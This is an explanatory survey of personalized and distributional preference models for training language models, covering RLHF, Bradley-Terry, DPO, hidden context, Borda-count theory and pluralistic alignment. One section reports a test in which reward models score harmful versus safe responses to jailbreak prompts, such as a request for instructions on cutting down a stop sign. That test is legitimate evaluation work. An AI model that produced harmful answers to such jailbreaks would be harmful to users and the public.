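# Personalized, distributional and hidden-context preference models

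## One reward model for many people: the standard method and its assumption

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person will choose. Developers use preference models to train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people like. The standard method is to pool judgments from many people and fit one preference model to all of them. Personalized, distributional and hidden-context preference models modify this method to keep some information about how people differ. Some predict a spread of judgments for each response, some infer which group a user resembles, and some learn the tastes of a single user.

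### From comparisons to a trained model

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then web text about senators, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a model with further training, produced the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Part of that further training is preference training, which relies on comparisons between answers. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

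The usual method goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, hired contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, of which a ranking of nine responses contains 36. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Third, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This three-step procedure is called reinforcement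 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability for every possible response to each prompt.

To get from choices to rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

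The predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because only differences count. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. With a difference of 1 in favor of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice against the prediction pulls the two rewards closer together.

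The policy should then earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes this goal as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. This penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to the text in the comparisons it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

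Their own method, direct preference optimization or DPO, drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of a response y and π₀(y) for the starting model's. The policy that best meets the goal just described has a known form, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

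Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the last term cancels. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of only the policy and the starting model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The same expression shows that a response favored by a minority of judges can almost disappear from the policy's output. Suppose the starting model produces responses A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1, so that 73 percent of choices favor A. If β is 1, the ideal policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the 73 to 27 split. If β is 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often, so users almost never see B, even though 27 percent of choices favored it.

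RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks whose answers a program can check. But most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models, so their assumptions still affect current practice.

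### The person who is missing from the formula

The reward in these formulas depends on the prompt and the response, but not on who is judging. Fitting one such function to pooled comparisons therefore assumes that everyone shares a single scale of better and worse, and that any choice against that scale is noise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this treats differences between people as error to average away, when those differences carry information.

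The InstructGPT team knew about the problem. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. They would agree at that rate if every comparison split them 84 to 16, but also if they were unanimous on 46 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. The data was also shaped by the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases, and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts.

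The same work also contains some evidence for pooling. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors in the training groups. A scale learned from some contractors evidently applied to others as well. It is less clear how well it would apply to the public, since all the contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured their agreement with the researchers.

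Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They write the value of a response a as u(a, z) rather than u(a), where z is the hidden context and varies from one judgment to the next. The pooled data contain only an average over z, which is the share of cases in which a has a higher value than b, with ties counting half.

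They list four sources. The first is partial observability, where the judge knows something that the model does not receive, such as the day of the week or the month. The second is multiple objectives. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the combined data receives no input indicating which instruction applied. The third is differences between people, whose identities are lost when developers merge their judgments anonymously. The fourth is noisy or irrational choice. If a person's estimate of each response varies at random around a stable value, that variation is itself an unrecorded z.

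In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. If 80 percent of customers have high incomes and all prefer the other content, while the remaining 20 percent all prefer the grant information, the fitted reward difference is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39, in favor of the other content. The difference would be the same whether the grant information is a minor convenience to the poorer customers or determines whether they can afford college. When there are many responses, the pooled ranking orders them by their average probability of beating the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

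### Why noise and disagreement look alike

Pooled comparisons can fail to separate random variation in each person's choices from lasting differences between people, because both enter the average over z in the same way. Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 50 choose each. All of them might be indifferent, with a reward difference of 0, and equally likely to choose either. Or half might have a reward difference of 5 in favor of A, and so choose A more than 99 percent of the time, while the other half have the same difference in favor of B. The expected split is 50/50 in both situations, so the pooled model fits a reward difference of 0 in both.

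If everyone is indifferent, either response will do, but if people are evenly opposed, either response is wrong for half of them, and a compromise might be better or worse than both. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. A figure of 73 percent can come from a group whose members all lean mildly toward the same response, or from a group in which 73 percent firmly prefer one response and 27 percent firmly prefer the other.

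Having more people judge the same pair would not show whether they are indifferent or opposed, because it would only measure the 50 percent more precisely. Telling the two apart takes more than one judgment from the same person. If researchers asked everyone to judge the pair again, indifferent people would repeat their first choice about half the time and opposed people about 99 percent of the time. A less tedious method is to record who made each choice and check whether the people who chose A also agree with each other on related questions. The InstructGPT data were poorly suited to either check. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, and they acknowledged that several labels for each would have helped to locate disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible scores for a response,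 to detect where hidden context matters.

### Four things a developer might want instead

Once disagreement is detected, a language model could still respond to it in several ways. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, and serving one individual is a fourth goal that overlaps with them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three forms with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets, which also works as an example for the fourth goal. In the paper's invented figures, 50 percent of the population wants broad expansion, 30 percent wants expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent wants to keep current access.

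Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the opinions a public finds acceptable at a given time. The model's answer would set out all three positions. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures: the share of the positions people hold that appear in the answer, and the share of the positions in the answer that people hold. An answer with the first two positions and a third that nobody supports would score two thirds on both. The hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they warn that a badly chosen range of views produces false balance.

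With steerable pluralism, the model follows a specified perspective. If told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it would consistently answer the question with that priority. Steering can change the answer and still fail, because a model given the name of a group can produce a caricature of it. Someone also has to decide which perspectives users may choose.

Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer. Asked the same question many times, the model would favor broad expansion in 50 percent of runs, exemptions in 30 percent and current access in 20 percent. This is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey, but often undesirable elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers. A model can also match the whole population while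 being wrong about the groups within it. In another invented case from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80 and 20 percent of the time, and the model assigns 20 percent to the first group and 80 to the second. Its overall figure of 50 percent is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 points.

If a resident who uses a wheelchair asks the question, a model steered toward people with limited mobility would probably argue for exemptions. But this resident may want broad expansion, because fewer cars make the streets easier to cross, and may want the answer in three lines. The assistant can't infer these preferences from the group, so it has to learn them from what the resident says or has chosen before, and the resident judges whether it succeeded.

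Writers disagree about how to classify personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts it under steerable pluralism, with the user's values as the perspective to follow. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighboring problem because success at one does not imply success at the other. Their separation is more useful for interpreting evidence. For example, an assistant could predict every resident's opinion correctly and never show any of them an opposing view. Conversely, a model that matched the city's 50, 30 and 20 percent split by picking answers at random in those proportions would give the resident in the wheelchair the preferred answer only half the time.

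Each kind of evidence therefore supports a different claim about a method. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions about how people choose. Agreement with a survey is evidence about how common different answers are in the population the survey sampled. In a test with simulated users, a method may only recover preferences that the researchers wrote into the simulation, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that a plausible synthetic persona is not equivalent to a sampled respondent. Correct predictions of a real person's recorded choices are stronger evidence about that person, but they don't show whether an assistant trained on those predictions would serve the person better. To find that out, researchers have to let people use the assistant.

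## Theory: what pooled comparisons can and cannot reveal

Some limits of pooled comparisons follow from mathematics alone, whatever model a developer trains. The basic result concerns the order in which a pooled reward model ranks responses when hidden context affects people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks them by Borda count. With n options, the Borda count of option a is

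BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over all n options b, of P(a beats b)

Here P(a beats b) is the probability that a random judge prefers a to b, and an option beats itself with probability 1/2. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

The proof uses the fact that, when the training loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted number of wins for each option, summed over its opponents, equals the number in the data. Suppose a has a higher Borda count than b but no higher a reward. Then the model predicts that a does no better than b against any third option and wins at most half of its comparisons with b, so a's predicted total is no higher than b's. But a's actual total is higher, which contradicts the match between predicted and actual totals. The result still holds with the usual penalty on large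 rewards.

Illustrative utilities for the Pell Grant example show what this ranking leaves out. Suppose that showing the grant information has utility −1 for each high-income customer and +10 for each low-income customer, and that omitting it has utility 0 for everyone. If 80 percent of customers are high-income, the average utility of showing it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, higher than the 0 for omitting it. But only 20 percent of customers prefer to see it, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, compared with (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 for omitting it.

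If the gain to low-income customers is 3 instead of 10, the average becomes −0.2 and leaving the information out is better. Every customer still makes the same choice, so the comparisons are identical in both cases and no algorithm could tell from them which option has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns only from such comparisons will rank options by average utility incorrectly for some population. They also construct a case in which the Borda ranking differs from the ranking by average utility even though most people prefer the option with the higher average in every pair.

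The two rankings agree when hidden context acts as the same kind of noise on every option. A person's deviation on an option is their utility for it minus the average over everyone. If these deviations are independent across options and follow the same distribution, then under a mild condition on the distribution's shape, the Borda count and the average utility give the same order. Random slips of judgment might satisfy this. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because everyone has the same utility for leaving the information out, while utility for showing it deviates from the average by −2.2 for most customers and +8.8 for the rest.

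Borda count also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so a person with very strong feelings has little more influence than anyone else. This is a defect when strong feelings reflect real need, as with a student who can't otherwise pay for college, but it prevents people from gaining influence through strong feelings that don't. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

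Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, A, C. The Borda counts are 0.70 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.17 for C. If the 40 percent pretend to prefer C to A, A falls to 0.57 and B comes first. To do this deliberately, contractors would need to guess how others will judge, so the risk is probably greater where an organized group supplies much of the feedback.

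### The alternatives that happen to be in the data

In practice, pairs don't appear equally often, because the language model generating the responses produces some kinds more than others. A response's Borda count is then its probability of beating another response sampled from the model's mix of responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the ranking can change with this mix, even with unlimited data.

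In one example, half of the users give responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average, at 5, and beats A in 50.2 percent of their direct comparisons. But A beats C 57 percent of the time and B beats C only 52 percent, so the pooled ranking of A and B depends on how often C is sampled. If C makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses and A and B share the rest equally, B ranks above A. If C makes up 4 percent, A ranks above B, although no user likes C best. The order of A and B can also depend on how noisily people choose. When the three responses appear equally often, A comes first, but halving every reward difference in the choice formula puts B first.

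Their example about the length of summaries has three equally large groups, with these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A medium summary beats a long one with probability 0.047 in the first group and 0.731 in each of the other two, which averages 0.503. Its average probability of beating a short summary is also 0.503. The pooled model therefore ranks medium first, although its average reward is the lowest.

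This tiny margin has a substantial effect on a trained policy. Suppose the starting model produces the three lengths equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. DPO then produces medium summaries about 14 percent more often than either long or short ones. The best policy for the average reward would produce long and short summaries each about 28 times as often as medium ones.

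To see whether real opinions behave like this, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided respondents into Republican-leaning (45 percent), Democratic-leaning (48 percent) and neither (7 percent), and inferred each group's rewards from how often it gave each answer. With all four answers sampled equally, the Borda ranking put the third answer on the scale first, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the Republican-leaning group's first preference, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

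Shirali and colleagues picked that question as an illustration, but they also checked 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing the mix could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them, or 20 percent, and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23 percent of the probability was enough to change the ranking. They inferred rewards from survey answers and assumed that everyone in a political group had the same ones, so the results don't show how often the mix affects rankings of chatbot responses.

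### Averages and variances

In the grant example, people always chose the option that was better for them. If they choose with Bradley-Terry noise instead, the strength of a person's preferences shows in how consistently that person chooses over many choices, but it does not show in an anonymous pool of choices from different people.

Suppose 20 percent of people have a reward difference of 10 in favor of A, and 80 percent have a difference of 1 in favor of B. Then 41.5 percent of choices go to A. A second population, in which everyone has a difference of 0.34 in favor of B, produces the same percentage. The average reward favors A by 1.2 in the first population and B by 0.34 in the second. The variance in the difference across people is about 19 in the first and 0 in the second.

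Shirali and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends beyond the Bradley-Terry formula. If choice probabilities vary continuously with reward differences, no algorithm that sees only anonymous choices is guaranteed to beat chance at ranking responses by average reward in every population. Most practical methods are M-estimators, which fit a model by minimizing a loss averaged over the data points. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance across users from anonymous choices, where consistency means converging on the right value as the data grow.

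If the data link two choices by the same person, even anonymously, a developer can estimate how much choice probabilities vary from person to person, and from that the approximate variance in rewards. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to add an approximate correction to DPO. In their small simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved toward those with the highest average reward.

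If every group judges every pair, a developer can learn the average reward exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the groups agree on A rather than B are exp(the sum of their reward differences), so the logarithm of those odds, divided by the number of groups, is the average difference. For the long and medium summaries above, all three groups choose "long" 6.9 percent of the time and "medium" 2.5 percent of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is 1, and a third of 1 is 0.33, which is how far the average reward for long exceeds the average for medium. But the groups agree on only 9.4 percent of such pairs, and the developer has to discard the rest.

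Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable in direct methods such as DPO once there are more than three groups. Their proof covers losses that depend on the prompt and the two responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to those responses. Any such loss that leads to the right policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

They also tested the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B with three invented groups that cared about length. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7 percent of test cases, compared with 67.4 percent for ordinary DPO. But they drew new judgments for each pair until the groups agreed, so the test doesn't account for the discarded judgments. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the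 comparisons. This uses all the data, but it requires knowing each judge's group and training several models.

### What a second choice or a third option adds

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes more exactly what different kinds of feedback reveal. It separates three quantities for each comparison: the overall lean toward one response, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of people who have no strict preference but must choose anyway. Anonymous forced choices determine only the lean. So an even split can come from random choice, firm opposition, or people who would all have answered "neither" if they could.

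Repeated questions to the same person measure the lasting disagreement, and a "neither" option measures the share without a preference. For repeats there is a simple formula. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's average score. Then

(rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with himself or herself) = τ/2

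In the earlier example of an even split, τ is 0 if everyone is indifferent. If the two camps have opposite reward differences of 5, τ is about 0.97, because a person asked twice gives different answers only about 1.3 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that, for a given person, the two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like firm preferences, so the repeated questions should be spaced apart. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data built from their proofs, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real annotators behave.

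Fitting a mixture model, which treats the population as a few groups with a reward function each, requires the whole distribution of tastes, not just the variance of one comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one binary choice per person isn't generally enough to recover that distribution, however many people take part. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. If half of the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the weights are.

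Choices among three options can reveal differences that pooled pairwise choices hide. Suppose short, medium and long summaries have lengths of −1, 0 and +1, and a person's reward is the length times w for half of the population and times −w for the other half. Pooled choices between any two summaries still split evenly. But when people choose among all three, the share who pick medium is 1/(1 + exp(w) + exp(−w)) in both halves. This is 33 percent if w is 0, 24 percent if w is 1, and 5 percent if w is 3, so it shows how strongly people feel about length. For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three from each of infinitely many people identifies the distribution of weights, provided the features of the options vary enough and some mild conditions hold. The result applies to linear rewards with known features,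 whereas a language model's reward function has to learn its features as well.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairs almost always reveal the groups if the population has exactly two Bradley-Terry groups and there are at least five options. The exceptions have measure zero, so scores picked at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one. Five options might be enough because they form ten pairs, and there are only nine unknowns: four relative scores for each group and the size of one group. Four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

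This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which rule out methods that work for every population with any number of groups. It is also hard to use in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer knows the exact probability for every pair of the same five options, whereas preference datasets for language models often contain a single judgment on each pair. Rankings are more informative because someone who ranks A above B and B above C reveals two preferences held by the same person, while two anonymous comparisons might come from members of different groups.

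### How to combine the groups' rewards

Even a developer who knew every group's rewards would have to combine them to train one policy for everybody. Shirali and colleagues argue that the only well-defined way to do this is an affine combination, a fixed weighted sum plus a constant. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, a sensible method of combining rewards shouldn't depend on a constant added to all of one group's rewards.

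MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, fails this test. With the rewards in the summary table, it selects medium, which gives every group 1, while each other length gives some group 0. Adding 10 to every reward of the groups that prefer short and medium summaries changes nobody's choices, but the lowest rewards become 0 for short, 1 for medium and 4 for long, so MaxMin-RLHF now selects long. Maximizing the average reward leaves short and long tied in both cases, because the added constants raise all three averages by the same amount.

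The proof extends this to every rule that gives each response a combined score based on the groups' rewards for it. If adding constants to the groups' rewards never changes the difference between two combined scores, that difference can depend only on the differences in the groups' rewards. If the rule is also continuous, or if a higher reward for a group never lowers the score, the rule must be affine.

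The paper states the requirement more loosely, as keeping the same ordering of responses, and the result isn't quite true under that wording. The exponential of the average reward is a counterexample because it keeps its ordering when constants change but isn't affine. Requiring the trained policy to stay the same, which is the paper's motivation for the result, rules out this counterexample. The worst-off rule fails under either wording.

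The other premises are easier to dispute. One is that a response's score depends only on its own rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues instead propose minimizing the largest regret, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not getting the policy that is best for it. Regret is a difference between rewards, so the constants cancel, and the rule selects the medium summary of the three whatever their values. But a group's regret also depends on which other responses are available, so adding a response that one group loves can change the choice among the old ones.

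The proof also assumes that comparisons are the only evidence. If people also said which responses were unacceptable to them, a developer who assumed that the threshold of acceptability means the same to everyone could use it as a common zero for rewards, and the worst-off rule would then have a definite answer. The proof also needs a large set of responses whose rewards fill a continuous range, which is a reasonable assumption for text.

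Averaging tacitly assumes that every group's rewards are in the same unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, that unit comes from the consistency of people's choices, so a group that chooses carefully appears to care more than one that chooses hastily. If each group's rewards could be scaled by an unknown factor as well as shifted, the average would be undefined too. An affine combination also need not weigh everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues regard the average as the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The argument is therefore a good one against applying the worst-off rule to rewards learned from comparisons alone, but a much weaker one for using the average.

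### Competition among personalized models

The discussion so far concerns a developer who wants to serve everyone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asks whether users could do well when providers have other aims, such as selling a drug. In its model, each provider commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that is best for her, talks to its AI and acts on what she learns. With personalization, a provider can commit to a different way of conversing for each user.

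The main theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own models. In such an equilibrium, each user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the relevant providers know. Suppose a user were doing worse. Any of the relevant providers could then win her over by offering her the aligned model, without changing what other users get. In equilibrium none of them gains by doing so, so the aligned model serves none of their interests in her better than the present one. But the theorem assumes that her interests are a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights, so the aligned model couldn't serve her better either, which contradicts the supposition that she was doing worse.

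Without personalization, the same market can fail. The paper's counterexample has two providers and two users, and each provider gains a little if one user learns the truth but loses more if the other does. When both users must get the same model, both providers prefer to reveal nothing. The users can end up with a utility of 0.01, when full information would have given them 1.

The theorem depends heavily on its condition about interests. Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe whichever of two companies' drugs is right for the patient. If each company profits only when the doctor correctly prescribes its drug, the companies' interests add up to the doctor's and the theorem applies. But if each profits from every prescription of its drug, right or wrong, no weighting of their interests matches hers, so the theorem does not apply.

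The guarantee also requires a provider's interests to separate into one part for each user, and small departures from this matter more as the market grows. The guarantee weakens by twice the size of the departure, multiplied by the weight the user puts on each provider's interest in her and divided by the weight that provider puts on her. With a million users of similar importance to a provider, a departure of one part in a million could make the guarantee empty.

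The theorem assumes that users know how well each AI model serves them before they choose, and it leaves out prices and any influence of the conversation on what users want. Collina and colleagues checked the condition about interests on OpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted sums of the providers' utilities approximated the groups' utilities well, and more providers improved the fit, although some groups were harder to match. This supports the condition for survey opinions but doesn't test whether real providers would compete as the theorem describes.

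## Tests on anonymous ratings: predicting a spread of judgments

Several methods train a reward model on anonymous comparisons to predict a spread of judgments, although such comparisons can't determine how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues test two versions of one such method, which they call distributional preference learning.

### From one score to a distribution

The mean-and-variance model gives each response a mean score μ and a variance σ², and assumes that its scores follow a normal distribution. It predicts a comparison by asking how likely a random draw from A's distribution is to exceed a random draw from B's:

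P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. As in Bradley-Terry training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose A has mean 2 and variance 9, and B has mean 1 and variance 1. The means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of the difference is √10, or 3.16, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is Φ(0.316) = 0.62. The loss is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.98 if the person chose B. If both variances were 0.5, that probability would be 0.84 with the same means.

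The model can learn a response's variance because a higher variance moves its win rate toward 50 percent against both weaker and stronger opponents. Against an opponent with variance 1 and a mean 2 points lower, a response with variance 1 should win 92 percent of the time, and a response with variance 9 only 74 percent. If the opponent's mean is 2 points higher instead, the win rates should be 8 and 26 percent. A response usually appears in only a few comparisons, so in practice the model has to learn these patterns from similar responses.

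The categorical model assigns a probability to each score in a fixed, evenly spaced list instead of using a normal distribution, so the distribution can have two peaks. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. For example, a response that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability would win half of its comparisons with a response that always scores 1.

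To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the r² of ordinary regression:

r² = (variance of mean scores across responses) / (the same variance + the average variance within a response's distribution)

If the first variance is 3 and the second is 1, r² is 0.75, and the model attributes the remaining quarter of the variation to hidden context.

Statisticians call this spread aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from scarce data and, unlike the spread, shrinks as data accumulate. For example, a model that has seen few legal questions may be unsure how to score a legal answer that every judge would like. Distributional preference learning is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Its predicted spread may be wrong on unfamiliar text, and the output doesn't indicate when it is.

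### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. For both models, r² was lowest on the combined data, so it reflected the mixture even though neither model received the labeling instruction as an input. But the two models gave different estimates of the share of hidden context in the helpfulness data, 11 percent and 37 percent, so r² is better suited to comparing datasets under one model than to measuring the absolute amount of hidden context.

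A second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had a safe response and a harmful one, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured, for ordinary prompts, how often each model agreed with people about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
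|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

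Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also applied risk aversion, ranking responses by their 0.01 quantile, the score that a response has a 1 percent chance of falling below. When they ranked responses by their means instead, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. In the earlier example, A has the higher mean, but its 0.01 quantile is 2 − 2.33 × 3 = −5.0, while B's is 1 − 2.33 × 1 = −1.3, so a risk-averse developer chooses B. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance, so the refusal had the higher 0.01 quantile.

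A developer who knew which instruction applied to each comparison could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. The low quantile is useful when nobody recorded the instruction, or when contractors interpreted the same instruction differently. The test also covers only how reward models rank existing responses, since the researchers didn't train an assistant on the risk-averse scores.

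Risk aversion penalizes any response that some people dislike, whether or not it is harmful. In the Pell Grant example, showing the grant information has a higher average utility than leaving it out. But its utility for high-income customers is −1, so its 0.01 quantile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out. A risk-averse model would therefore omit the information even if it predicted the whole distribution correctly.

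### What the spread measures

These models are also subject to Shirali and colleagues' proof that variance across users can't be estimated consistently from anonymous choices. They still produce a variance because they make extra assumptions. The mean-and-variance model assumes normal distributions, and both models assume that the scores of the two responses are independent draws. Real judges violate the independence assumption because the same person scores both responses. Suppose two answers share a blunt tone that half of the judges love and half hate, and one answer is better written. Everyone might choose the better-written answer, in which case the comparison wouldn't reveal the disagreement over tone.

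The predicted variance can also be high without lasting disagreement, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random wavering in each person's choices as hidden context. The variance therefore indicates how unpredictable comparisons with a response are, given its text. The combined HH-RLHF data suited this indicator well because the researchers already knew why the choices conflicted.

The model's means and standard deviations are also ambiguous, even if its assumptions are true. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. These constants could even differ between prompts, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Such changes don't affect the ranking of responses to one prompt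 by a low quantile, but they can change comparisons of variances between prompts and an r² calculated over many prompts.

### Graded labels from several annotators

Asking people how strongly they prefer a response is one way to fix the unit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this with two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could call their preference slight or significant, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out. Annotators diverged on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

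The researchers also read samples of these contested pairs to find the causes of disagreement. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and factual or other errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent. The researchers made these judgments themselves and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If they are right, much of the spread in such data concerns how long or how technical an answer should be.

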